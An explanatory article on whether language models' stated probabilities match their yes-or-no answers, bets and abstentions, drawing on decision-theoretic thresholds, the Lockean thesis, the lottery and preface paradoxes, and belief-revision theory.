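# Consistency between a model's stated probabilities and its yes-or-no answers over time

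## When do a probability and a yes-or-no answer agree?

A forecaster who is unsure whether something will happen can both give a probability and answer yes or no. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do both, often in one conversation. Philosophers have long argued about which yes-or-no answers a given probability permits, and statisticians have long argued about what makes a series of forecasts reliable. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether language models' answers, bets and refusals to answer follow from the probabilities the models state.

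Suppose a user asks a model for the chance of rain tomorrow and it replies "70%". The user then asks "Will it rain tomorrow?" and it replies "no". The replies contradict each other if they concern the same claim and rest on the same evidence, and if "yes" means "more likely than not". In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails.

Whether a probability and a yes-or-no answer agree depends on what the answer is for. If the user will cancel an outdoor wedding on a "yes", and cancelling needlessly is ten times as bad as getting soaked, then "yes" is the better answer only when rain is at least 91% likely, and "no" is right at 70%. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built two-way decisions with five pairs of penalties for the two possible errors. The penalties put the threshold, the probability at or above which the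 answer should be yes, at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. At a probability of 70%, the answer should be yes under the three lower thresholds and no under the two higher ones. When the experimenters withheld a penalty, they counted only a refusal to decide as correct, since there was then no threshold. By that standard, the question "Will it rain?" on its own has no settled answer at 70%. Reading "yes" as "more likely than not" treats the two errors as equally bad, which is a sensible default.

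The two replies may also be about different claims. The 70% might be the chance of any rain in the town over 24 hours, while the "no" might be about the hour of the user's walk. Some speakers also say "yes" only when they are nearly sure. For them, a 70% chance of rain does not justify "yes", but it does not justify "no" either if "no" means that the day will be dry. The right reply would be "I can't say", which is not an option when the question allows only yes or no.

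If the "no" came from a separate conversation, it may have been based on different evidence than the probability was. A model's output depends on the text in its context, including any reasoning it has already written. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore distinguish the model, a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text. They found that different reasoning about the same case led to different probabilities. A 70% from one instance and a "no" from another might each fit its own context, though the user still has the problem that the answers are unstable.

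Chance can also produce the mismatch. A language model generates text by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) from a probability distribution. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30% when the model answers, about three runs in ten will end in "no". Only repeated runs can show whether a single "no" was typical.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *stated probability* is the number a model gives when asked how likely a claim is. A *committed answer* is a yes, a no or another definite choice that the model gives or acts on. An observer can see the stated probability and the committed answer, but can at best infer the credence. A *synchronisation principle*, which philosophers often call a bridge principle, is a rule for which committed answers may accompany which credences at the same time, for example "Answer yes when the claim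 is more likely than not."

### Four requirements

Besides agreement at one time, people want a forecaster to be calibrated, so that claims it gives a 70% probability come true 70% of the time. They want it to be coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability regardless of what happens. They also want it to change its probabilities reasonably as evidence comes in and keep them the same when there is no new evidence.

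The four invented forecasters below show that each of these can fail while the rest hold. They all forecast the same ten days, seven of them rainy. They use the "more likely than not" rule for their yes-or-no answers, and none of them learns anything new overnight.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain, evening before | Chance of rain, morning | Chance of a dry day, morning | "Will it rain?" | What fails |
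|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 30% | no | agreement at one time |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 10% | yes | calibration |
| Cleo | 70% | 70% | 50% | yes | coherence |
| Dev | 80% for five days, 60% for the other five | 70% | 30% | yes | change over time |

Ana's probabilities are well calibrated, but her yes-or-no answers contradict them every day. Ben's answers follow from his probabilities, but it rains on only 70% of the days to which he gives a 90% chance of rain. A calibration test alone would pass Ana and fail Ben. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for language models, between a decision-maker that holds miscalibrated beliefs in good faith and a model whose stated probabilities have little to do with what governs its decisions.

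Cleo's forecasts can all match the observed frequencies even if her two numbers each morning don't add up to 100%. Suppose that over ten days, seven of them rainy, she gives 70% to rain and 50% to a dry day. Over those ten days alone, her dry-day forecasts are miscalibrated, since only three days are dry. Now suppose that over another ten days, three of them rainy, she gives 30% to rain and 50% to a dry day. Her rain forecasts match the frequencies in both periods, and her dry-day forecasts match over the full twenty days, ten of which are dry. Her numbers are still incoherent every morning, adding up to 120% in the first period and 80% in the second.

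Dev's fault is easy to miss because his forecasts are calibrated both in the evening and in the morning. It rained on four of the five days to which he gave 80% the evening before, and on three of the five to which he gave 60%. His morning forecasts were all 70%, which also matches how often it rained. But between evening and morning he stopped distinguishing the wetter days from the drier ones, though he had learned nothing that would justify the change. The usual standard for changing one's mind is conditionalisation, which requires the new credence to equal the old credence given what one has just learned. Someone who has learned nothing should therefore keep the same credence. Philosophers dispute this requirement more than the others, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that constraints on beliefs at a single time are much more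 widely accepted than constraints across times.

### How to obtain a probability

Researchers have four main ways of getting a probability from a language model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates three of them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to get a model's probability is to ask for it. If the model replies "75%" to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the researcher records 0.75. This works on any model, but the reply is randomly sampled, so another run might produce 80%. The researcher can also ask the model to express its confidence in words. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers mark the lowest and highest confidence that hedged answers seemed to convey, then fitted a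 probability distribution to each expression. Such *verbal confidence* is easy to misread because it usually concerns the model's own answer. If a model answers "no" to the rain question and adds that it is 70% confident, it has given rain a 30% probability, which agrees with its "no".

A researcher with access to a model's output probabilities can measure its confidence without asking it to state a probability. The researcher can prompt it with "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and treat the probability it assigns to the token "True" as its confidence. Keeling and Street point out that these are probabilities of tokens rather than credences in claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the claim, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens, so the researcher divides the total for affirmations by the total for affirmations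 and denials. That step discards "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this difficulty because researchers can compare only the probabilities of the answer letters, as Terranova and colleagues do with A to D.

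Instead of asking a model for a probability, we can sample many answers and count how often each appears. If 95 of 100 runs name Fincher, the estimate is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the model draws. If a model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 84% and 16%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 60% and 40%. It would be odd if a user could change what a model believes by changing this setting. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and drawing from all tokens without cutting off the unlikely ones. They add that even then, no one has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

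A probe is a small, separate classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply, rather than from its output. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. Liu and colleagues traced most such disagreements in the two older models they studied to uncertainty in the probe or in the answer, so a disagreement alone doesn't show that the model had represented the correct answer internally. A probe can also track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a set of probes, trained on sentences without negations, whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the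 test included sentences with "not".

These methods often give different probabilities for the same model and question, so a figure such as 70% means little unless the reader knows which method the researcher used.

### How to obtain a commitment

A forced yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but a model at 51% and a model at 99% give the same answer. Allowing models to abstain separates doubt from denial, but the scorer must then decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention.

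A bet makes the payoffs explicit. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that puts an event at 60% and refuses a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. By staking one point to win two, the model could expect to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the refusal looks inconsistent unless the model is averse to risk. Bets are the classic way to measure human beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that they work for models, because a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. A hypothetical bet can still show whether a model applies stated payoffs to its own stated probability.

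Actions are closest to what users need from a model. Smolin and Wilder ask models whether to test a patient for kidney disease, or whether to vote out a player in Werewolf, a party game in which one player hides a hostile role. The choice of action depends on both a probability and a judgment of how bad each outcome would be, so an odd choice may come from either, unless the experimenter specifies how bad the outcomes are.

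Experimenters usually ask for the probability and the yes-or-no answer in separate, fresh conversations that share only the evidence. People who have just stated a belief may act differently because they stated it. This effect is hard to undo in people, but a model can start again with no trace of the earlier question, which is why Yamin, Tang and colleagues use separate conversations. If "70%" is already in the conversation, a later "yes" may show only that the model is staying consistent with the earlier text.

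Mentioning the stakes can also change the probability itself. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues first ask for a probability from the evidence alone and average five replies. They then open a new context that adds the payoffs and ask for a probability and an action together. Suppose the model first gives a 70% chance of rain, but after being told that cancelling a wedding would be costly, it gives 40% and answers "no" where the threshold is 50%. The "no" fits the 40%, but the model wrongly lowered the chance of rain because of the stakes. If the experimenters had asked for only one probability in a single conversation, they could not have distinguished this error from a failure to apply the rule. Using separate contexts adds random variation, which they have to measure by repeating the same prompts before they call a gap between two numbers a real shift.

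### Are these outputs beliefs?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this concerns belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the "70%" and the "no" in the rain case assert nothing and so cannot contradict each other, though a user deciding about the wedding would still want to know which to go by. Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a claim about mental states that help to explain behaviour. They find it plausible that such states exist but call the evidence inconclusive. For instance, a successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but something other than a belief could carry that information.

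Herrmann and Levinstein are more hopeful, and look inside the model. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate where one would expect the model to be right, is coherent, works the same way across subjects, and is used by the model in producing its output. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, describe an interpretationist view based on behaviour. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The two approaches can give different answers, since a model might behave predictably without having any single internal marker of truth.

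Researchers can run experiments on consistency without settling whether a model really has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden number. They estimate it from some of a model's replies about a case and use it to predict the model's other replies. They grant that a sceptic could accept every successful prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. On this view, stated probabilities and yes-or-no answers are reports, and researchers can test how well they fit the model's behaviour.

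One such test, from Yamin, Tang and colleagues, needs no assumption about what the model values. It takes all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of a disease and compares those the model chooses to treat with those it does not. If the treated patients turn out to have the disease more often, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated 30% left out, so the 30% cannot fully express the belief behind those decisions.

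## How probable must a claim be before the answer is yes?

The best-known synchronisation principle is the *Lockean thesis*, which holds that one should believe a claim exactly when one's credence in it reaches a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces the name to passages in which John Locke suggests that belief is just high enough credence. The thesis does not specify what the threshold should be. Its strong form requires the same threshold, say 90%, for every claim on every occasion, while its weak form lets the threshold vary, so that 70% could be enough for a "yes" about rain but not about a diagnosis.

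### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

One way to find the threshold is to ask what a right answer is worth and what a wrong one costs. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining gains nothing. If the claim has probability *p*, then "yes" is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This is zero or more when *p* is at least λ/(1 + λ), so that is the threshold for answering "yes" rather than abstaining. By the same reasoning, "no" is worth giving when *p* is at most 1/(1 + λ).

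If λ is 1, the threshold is 50%, and there is never a reason to prefer abstaining. If λ is 9, the threshold is 90%, and one should abstain when the probability is between 10% and 90%. If λ is 99, the threshold is 99%, and one should answer only when the probability is below 1% or above 99%. At a 70% chance of rain, "yes" has an expected score of 0.4 when λ is 1, −2 when λ is 9 and −29 when λ is 99. The 91% threshold for cancelling the outdoor wedding comes from the same formula with λ = 10, although the alternative to "yes" there was "no" rather than abstaining.

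### The same formula for belief

Several philosophers have argued that belief works like this too, when only truth matters. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Each true belief adds *R* to her score, each false one subtracts *W*, and a claim she doesn't believe adds nothing. The expected score for believing a claim with probability *p* is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, so believing it is better than not believing it when *p* is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = λ, this is the formula for answers. Her total score is the sum over all her beliefs, so she can maximise it by deciding about each claim separately.

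Carl Hempel used this way of scoring in 1962, with *R* and *W* both equal to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that Hempel also required beliefs to include everything that follows from them, and that he would otherwise have reached the Lockean thesis. Dorst drops this requirement and argues that the penalty for a false belief must be larger than the reward for a true one. If it were smaller, someone about to toss a fair coin would do well to believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, since one belief is sure to be true. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, the threshold is two-thirds.

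The argument doesn't fix the ratio of *W* to *R*, so two people with the same evidence and the same credence may rightly differ in what they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both have a credence of 65%. One sets *R* at 1 and *W* at 2, which gives a threshold of 67%, so this person suspends judgment. The other sets *R* at 2 and *W* at 3, which gives a threshold of 60%, so this person believes the claim.

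Dorst thinks that the ratio changes with the question as well as with the person, and gives examples that no single threshold fits. Most people think that three tosses of a coin will produce at least one head, which has a probability of 87.5%. But they would wait for more data if they were told that a new study puts the chance that a certain particle exists at 90%. And they will readily say that they think the first of three horses will win if the horses' chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Dorst's explanation is that "Who do you think will win?" calls for a name and so makes a wrong name matter less, which lowers the threshold until some answer passes. If this is right, only the weak form of the Lockean thesis describes what people call believing.

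The accuracy argument depends on scoring beliefs only by whether they are true or false. Easwaran grants that this leaves out evidence, consistency and justification, except where a concern for truth already explains why they matter. Anyone who thinks a belief also needs the right kind of evidence, or has to fit with one's other beliefs, will reject the scoring and therefore the argument for a threshold based on it.

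### The lottery and the preface

The oldest objection to the Lockean thesis, Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961, relies on the requirement that beliefs be consistent with one another. A fair lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will win, so each ticket has a 99% probability of losing. If the threshold for belief is 90%, then for each ticket one should believe that it will lose, and one should also believe that some ticket will win. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true.

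Raising the threshold does not remove the contradiction, because for any threshold *t* below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets produces it again. At a threshold of 99.9%, for example, 1,001 tickets are enough.

Under the scoring rule, though, the contradictory answers score better than abstaining. With λ = 9, someone who says "it will lose" of all 100 tickets is right 99 times and wrong once, so is certain to score 99 − 9 = 90 points. Someone who abstains throughout scores zero. A concern for accuracy can therefore justify a ban on inconsistent beliefs only for small sets of claims. When *n* claims cannot all be true, believing them all scores at most (*n* − 1)*R* − *W*, which is negative only if *n* is less than 1 + *W*/*R*. With λ = 9, the ban covers sets of up to nine claims.

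Defenders of the Lockean thesis accept the 101 beliefs and deny that one must believe the conjunction of everything one believes. They have a good reason, because small risks add up. The chance that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose is 90%, which just reaches the threshold, while the chance that tickets 1 to 11 will all lose is 89%, which doesn't. But someone who reasons this way can believe each of eleven premises and not believe the conclusion they jointly entail, which makes it hard to see what deductive arguments are for.

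The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, shows that we can't solve the problem in general by ruling out beliefs based only on a statistic, such as the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. An author has researched every claim in a book and believes them all. Every earlier book on the subject has turned out to contain mistakes, so the author writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Suppose the book makes 230 claims, each with a probability of 99%, and that errors in them are independent. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90%, so a threshold of 90% supports belief in every claim and in the preface as well. Unlike the ticket holder, the author has good, specific evidence for each claim. Littlejohn's *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?* describes a similar case, in which someone memorises a phone book and then reads on a torn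 slip that one entry is wrong, but the part identifying the entry is missing.

### Why no simple rule avoids the problem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than a threshold would escape these paradoxes. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, proved that a large class of rules cannot. They consider any rule that specifies which sets of beliefs may accompany which credences. The rule may allow several sets of beliefs for the same credences, and a claim counts as required only if it belongs to all of them. They then show that no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

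| Condition | What it demands | What giving it up costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule permits every set of credences that obeys the laws of probability. | The rule must forbid some ordinary credences, such as those about a fair lottery. |
| Consistency and deductive closure | Beliefs can all be true together, and include everything that follows from them. | One may believe two premises and not their conjunction, or even hold beliefs that contradict each other. |
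| Certainty preservation | A credence of 1 requires belief. | Someone certain of rain need not believe that it will rain. |
| Non-looseness | In at least one case, a credence below 1 requires belief. | Nothing short of certainty ever obliges anyone to believe anything. |
| Acceptance locality | Whether one must believe a claim depends only on one's credence in that claim. | Knowing that a claim has a probability of 95% no longer settles whether to believe it. |

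The theorem applies only when claims are logically connected, as claims about the tickets in one lottery are. If the only logical connections are between each claim and its own negation, as in a list of unrelated quiz questions, any threshold between 50% and 100% meets all five conditions.

Dietrich and List regard inconsistency as a serious fault but are less strict about deductive closure, since no real person believes everything that follows from their beliefs. They show that a threshold can work if beliefs must be consistent but need only include what follows from each belief on its own. The threshold must then be above (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest set of claims that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. In the 100-ticket lottery, *k* is 100, so the threshold must be above 99%, and nobody has to believe that a given ticket will lose,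 because its chance of losing is exactly 99%. The more connected the claims are, the closer the threshold must be to certainty.

They prefer to give up locality and let belief in one claim depend on credences in others. One of their proposals applies the threshold to the conjunction of everything a person believes. If that conjunction must have a probability above 90%, a person may pick any nine tickets in the lottery and believe that they will lose, but may not believe the same of a tenth. The beliefs are then consistent and closed, although nothing determines which nine tickets to pick. Hannes Leitgeb's theory also gives up locality, because its threshold depends on the person's other credences.

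Even with a fixed threshold, whether beliefs fit together can depend on the pattern of credences. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition. Each possibility allowed by the core claim, which is the least probable claim that meets the threshold, must be more probable than everything the core excludes put together. Suppose tomorrow will bring either rain (60%), snow (30%) or dry weather (10%). With a threshold of 90%, the core is "rain or snow", and the beliefs are closed because rain and snow are each more probable than dry weather. Raising the threshold can break closure. A threshold of 60% works, with "rain" as the core, but 65% fails because "rain or snow" (90%) and "rain or dry" (70%) both pass while "rain", which follows from them, does not.

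### Is belief more than high credence?

How much these results matter depends on what belief is. Dorst holds that believing a claim is just being confident enough of it, given what matters in the context. The best evidence for this is how people talk. It sounds odd to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is", and someone who sees a forecast of 70% will readily say "I think it will rain". Easwaran holds the reverse, that the beliefs are real and the probabilities are a convenient way to summarise them. Many sets of probabilities will usually fit the same beliefs equally well, which would explain why people find it hard to put an exact number on their confidence.

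Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* gives the hardest cases for reducing belief to credence. In the first, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in the city, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was, so the probability that it was the company's is 80%. In the second, the bus is green, and two companies run equal shares of the green buses. An eyewitness who is right 75% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company, so the probability that it did is 75%. Most courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company because the evidence is merely statistical, but a court might well accept the claim against the Green Bus Company. Buchak finds that belief follows the same pattern. The stakes are the same in both cases, so no threshold for belief, whether fixed or dependent on the stakes, could be met at 75%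 but not at 80%.

Buchak also describes a case in which someone loses a belief even though her credence in it rises. Kelly, a game show contestant, is 95% sure that she won't win, because she thinks a rival who hates her will choose the winner. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner. Her credence rises to 99%, but according to Buchak she no longer believes outright that she won't win, only that she almost certainly won't.

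In Buchak's bus cases, the credence based on statistics survives new evidence no worse than the one based on testimony. Adding a witness who is also right 75% of the time, but names the other company, lowers the probability from 80% to 57% in the blue-bus case and from 75% to 50% in the green-bus case. This counts against one possible defense of thresholds, that belief needs a credence that would survive new evidence and statistical credences are more fragile. Jackson (2020) looks for a single explanation of why belief and credence seem to respond differently to evidence in such cases, in lotteries and in hedged assertions. Julia Staffel also thinks that belief may require more than statistical evidence.

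Dorst replies that people routinely form opinions from statistics alone. A professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades in a class can tell a new student "I think you'll find it manageable". Buchak can accept this example, since she claims only that statistics sometimes fail to support a belief, and her clearest cases involve blame. If someone has stolen your phone, only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men steal phones ten times as often as women, it is 91% likely that Jake did it. Jake is the better bet, but he could fairly object if you accused him. So whether 91% is enough for a "yes" to "Did Jake take it?" seems to depend on whether the "yes" is a guess or an accusation.

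Others would drop belief altogether. Buchak counts Richard Jeffrey and David Christensen among those who hold that only credences matter. One argument for this view is that the standard theory of rational choice needs only credences and a measure of how good each outcome is. The view also avoids the lottery paradox, since a credence of 99% that each ticket will lose is compatible with certainty that one will win.

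Nobody can reason with credences alone. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, imagine Renzo, who must return a DVD within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. An express train will get him there for $3. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, so its expected cost is $2 + ½ × $5 = $4.50, and he takes the express. He ignores the small chances that fares have changed or that someone will rob him on the way. If he tried to consider every such possibility, he would run out of time. Ross and Schroeder conclude that to believe a claim is to treat it as true by default in one's reasoning. Wedgwood, in *Outright Belief*, similarly argues that decision-makers must treat some claims as if they were completely certain, and so need two sets of credences. A follower of Jeffrey could say that this is a shortcut for limited minds, but Buchak replies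 that even ideally rational people would need beliefs to hold one another responsible.

On the remaining view, the threshold for belief depends on the practical stakes. Ross and Schroeder, who oppose this view, illustrate its appeal with two lunches. A friend has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. When a guest with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah says it is the one on the right and hands it over. When the guest is her nephew, for whom peanut butter would be fatal, she gives him tuna instead. Her evidence about the sandwiches and her credence are the same both times. If almond butter is worth 1 point more to the nephew than tuna, and his death would mean a loss of 100,000 points, the formula puts the threshold at 99.999%. On the stakes-sensitive view, Sarah believes at the first lunch that the sandwich is almond butter but may not believe it at the second.

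But Sarah can use the formula to decide what to serve without changing her mind about the sandwich. Ross and Schroeder hold that she can keep her belief and not rely on it when a mistake would be so serious. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) argue in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that if the consequences of missing a train can change what the evidence justifies, it is hard to explain why a bribe or a threat cannot. They propose instead that the same evidence sometimes permits either believing a claim or suspending judgment, and that practical considerations then determine which to do.

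### Which principles survive?

When the payoffs are given, the threshold formula still holds despite all of these disputes, because it is a rule about what to do. Buchak denies that belief reduces to credence but still thinks credences should guide choices in which the stakes are mainly one's own. The strong Lockean thesis, which sets a single threshold for every claim, is much harder to defend. It ignores the stakes, conflicts with how people talk about what they think, and leads to inconsistent beliefs whenever a lottery is large enough. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum reports a consensus that relating belief to credence requires more than the Lockean thesis, and cites Leitgeb's theory and that of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly as attempts to supply it. Titelbaum also takes seriously the possibility that no general principle exists.

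Some weaker principles are easier to defend. Hardly anyone denies that a person who is certain of a claim should answer "yes". A person also shouldn't say "yes" to two claims that cannot both be true if a wrong answer loses more points (*W*) than a right one gains (*R*). The two answers together would score either *R* − *W* or −2*W*. Both are negative, so abstaining on both, which scores 0, is always better. Finally, someone who says "yes" to "Will it rain heavily?" should also say "yes" to "Will it rain?", because the second claim is at least as probable as the first. This last principle requires the stakes to be the same for both questions. For example, a town might sensibly order an evacuation at a 10% chance of a severe flood but not cancel a picnic at a 30% chance of rain.

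The principle most relevant to yes-or-no questions is that one should not believe what one thinks less likely than not. In Titelbaum's version, anyone who believes a claim should have more credence in it than in its negation. For answers, the principle follows from the scoring rule whatever the value of λ, as long as "yes" and "no" earn the same amount when right and lose the same amount when wrong. The expected score of "yes" minus that of "no" is then (1 + λ)(2*p* − 1), which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance therefore shouldn't say that it will rain, but someone who gives it more than 50% doesn't have to say so, since abstaining may have a higher expected score.

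The rule has two kinds of exception. The first occurs when one possible error is worse than the other. It can be right to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20%, though carrying one doesn't amount to saying that it will rain. The second occurs when a question has more than two possible answers. Dorst imagines a lottery in which Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people hold one each. If asked "Who do you think will win?", people would naturally name Steve, who has a 48% chance. If asked "Will Steve win or lose?", they would naturally say that he will lose. These replies answer different questions and come from the same credence, even though they seem contradictory.

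The principle can also conflict with consistency when the forecaster must answer "yes" or "no". Suppose the forecaster is asked whether each of the three horses, with chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, will win. Each is more likely to lose than to win, so the principle requires three noes, although one of the horses must win. To be consistent, the forecaster would have to say "yes" to the favourite at 45%. If abstaining is allowed, the forecaster can say "no" to the two outsiders and "I can't say" to the favourite. Those answers can all be true, but the two noes together entail that the favourite will win, which the forecaster has declined to say.

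## Do answers and probabilities stay in step when new evidence arrives?

When a forecaster whose answers fit her credences learns something new, she has to revise both. Probability theory covers the credences, and logicians have worked out separate rules for yes-or-no beliefs. If the two sets of rules conflict, her answers can stop fitting her credences even though she has applied both correctly.

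### Revising credences and revising beliefs

Suppose that one of three applicants, A, B or C, has got a job, and that a forecaster's credences are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. She then learns that it wasn't A. Under conditionalisation, or conditioning for short, her new credence in a claim *H* after learning *E* is

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H* and *E*) / *P*(*E*).

Her credence in B becomes 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and her credence in C becomes 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42. She sets her credence in A to 0 and scales up the other two until they add up to 1. B is still 1.4 times as probable as C, because conditioning never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

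The standard theory of revising yes-or-no beliefs is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues list its eight postulates in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*. Some are hard to dispute, such as the requirement to believe the evidence. The two that matter most here are Inclusion and Preservation. Inclusion allows only new beliefs that follow from the old ones together with the evidence. Preservation requires keeping all the old beliefs if the evidence is compatible with them. So if the evidence doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, one adds it to them and draws the logical consequences. If it does, one uses a ranking of the possibilities and believes that the truth is among the most plausible ones compatible with the evidence.

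The two theories, conditioning and AGM, agree completely about beliefs held with certainty. Genin, in *Full & Partial Belief*, reports Gärdenfors's proof that anyone who updates by conditioning, and believes exactly the claims she gives a credence of 1, obeys the AGM postulates for any evidence that had a positive probability. But conditioning can never lower a credence of 1, so she could never give up a belief. She should also be willing to risk a million dollars to win one dollar on anything she believes. The theories can disagree about less certain claims, which include most forecasts.

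### How a threshold fails

Suppose the forecaster believes a claim when her credence in it is at least 0.70. Before the news, she believes "A or B" (0.75) but not "A or C" (0.65) or "B or C" (0.60). She then learns that A didn't get the job. This is compatible with "A or B", so AGM requires her to keep that belief, which together with the news implies B. But her credence in B is only 0.58. She should answer "Did B get the job?" with "yes" if she goes by her revised beliefs, but with "I can't say" if she goes by her credences.

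Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the missing agreement *tracking*. An acceptance rule α assigns a set of beliefs α(*P*) to any credences *P*. If α(*P*) ∗ *E* stands for the result of revising those beliefs directly on evidence *E*, tracking requires that

α(*P*) ∗ *E* = α(*P*(· | *E*))

whenever *E* has a positive probability. Forming beliefs and then revising them must lead to the same place as updating the credences and then forming beliefs. One could meet this requirement trivially by working out the new credences and calling whatever they support the "revised" beliefs. Lin and Kelly therefore look for a way of revising beliefs that doesn't consult the probabilities each time.

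Genin explains why this would be useful. Someone might rely only on yes-or-no beliefs during the day, revising them as she goes, and work out her exact credences overnight. If her methods track, her beliefs will be the same in the morning. Otherwise, some of them will have changed even though she has learned nothing new.

When the methods disagree, the credences often seem right. In one of Genin's examples, the chance that Alice owns a certain Ford is 0.6, the chance that Bob does is 0.3, and the chance that nobody in the office does is 0.1. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 for belief therefore believes that Alice or Bob owns it. If they learn that Alice doesn't, their credence that Alice or Bob does falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and they no longer believe it. This seems reasonable, since they believed it mainly because Alice was likely to own the car. Lin and Kelly use a similar case to argue against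 Preservation.

But a threshold can also make someone give up a belief for no good reason. Lin and Kelly describe a lottery in which ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. With a threshold of 3/4, a person believes that tickets 2 and 3 will each lose, and therefore that ticket 1 will win. Then the organisers withdraw ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance rises to 2/3, but the person must stop believing that it will win, because 2/3 is below the threshold and the claim no longer follows from others that meet it.

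One can avoid this by setting different thresholds for different claims, but that creates another fault, because one doesn't now believe that ticket 2 will lose but would believe it after learning about ticket 3, whatever one learned. Lin and Kelly show that with three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 has at least one of these faults. Genin cites a proof by Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson that a low threshold, above 0.5 and no higher than about 0.618, satisfies the basic AGM postulates, provided that the beliefs are consistent and closed under logic. The job example fails this condition, because at a threshold of 0.60 the forecaster would believe "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", which cannot all be true.

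### Lin and Kelly's theorem and the odds rule

Lin and Kelly prove that the problem isn't peculiar to thresholds. When a question has at least three possible answers, no "sensible" acceptance rule can track conditioning while satisfying both Inclusion and Preservation. A rule is sensible if it meets four conditions:

- For each answer, there is some range of credences at which one believes it.
- There is some range of credences at which one believes only that the truth is among several answers.
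- One's beliefs are never inconsistent.
- Someone who believes an answer still believes it if its probability rises and the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

The proof shows that a rule with all the other properties must break the second condition by naming a single answer at almost every set of credences. Being able to say "A or B, but I can't say which" therefore requires giving up AGM revision or tracking.

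Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. Under their odds-based rule, which Isaac Levi had considered and rejected, a forecaster rejects an answer if the most probable answer is more than *t* times as probable as that answer. In the job example with *t* = 1.5, A is 1.6 times as probable as C, so the forecaster rejects C and believes "A or B".

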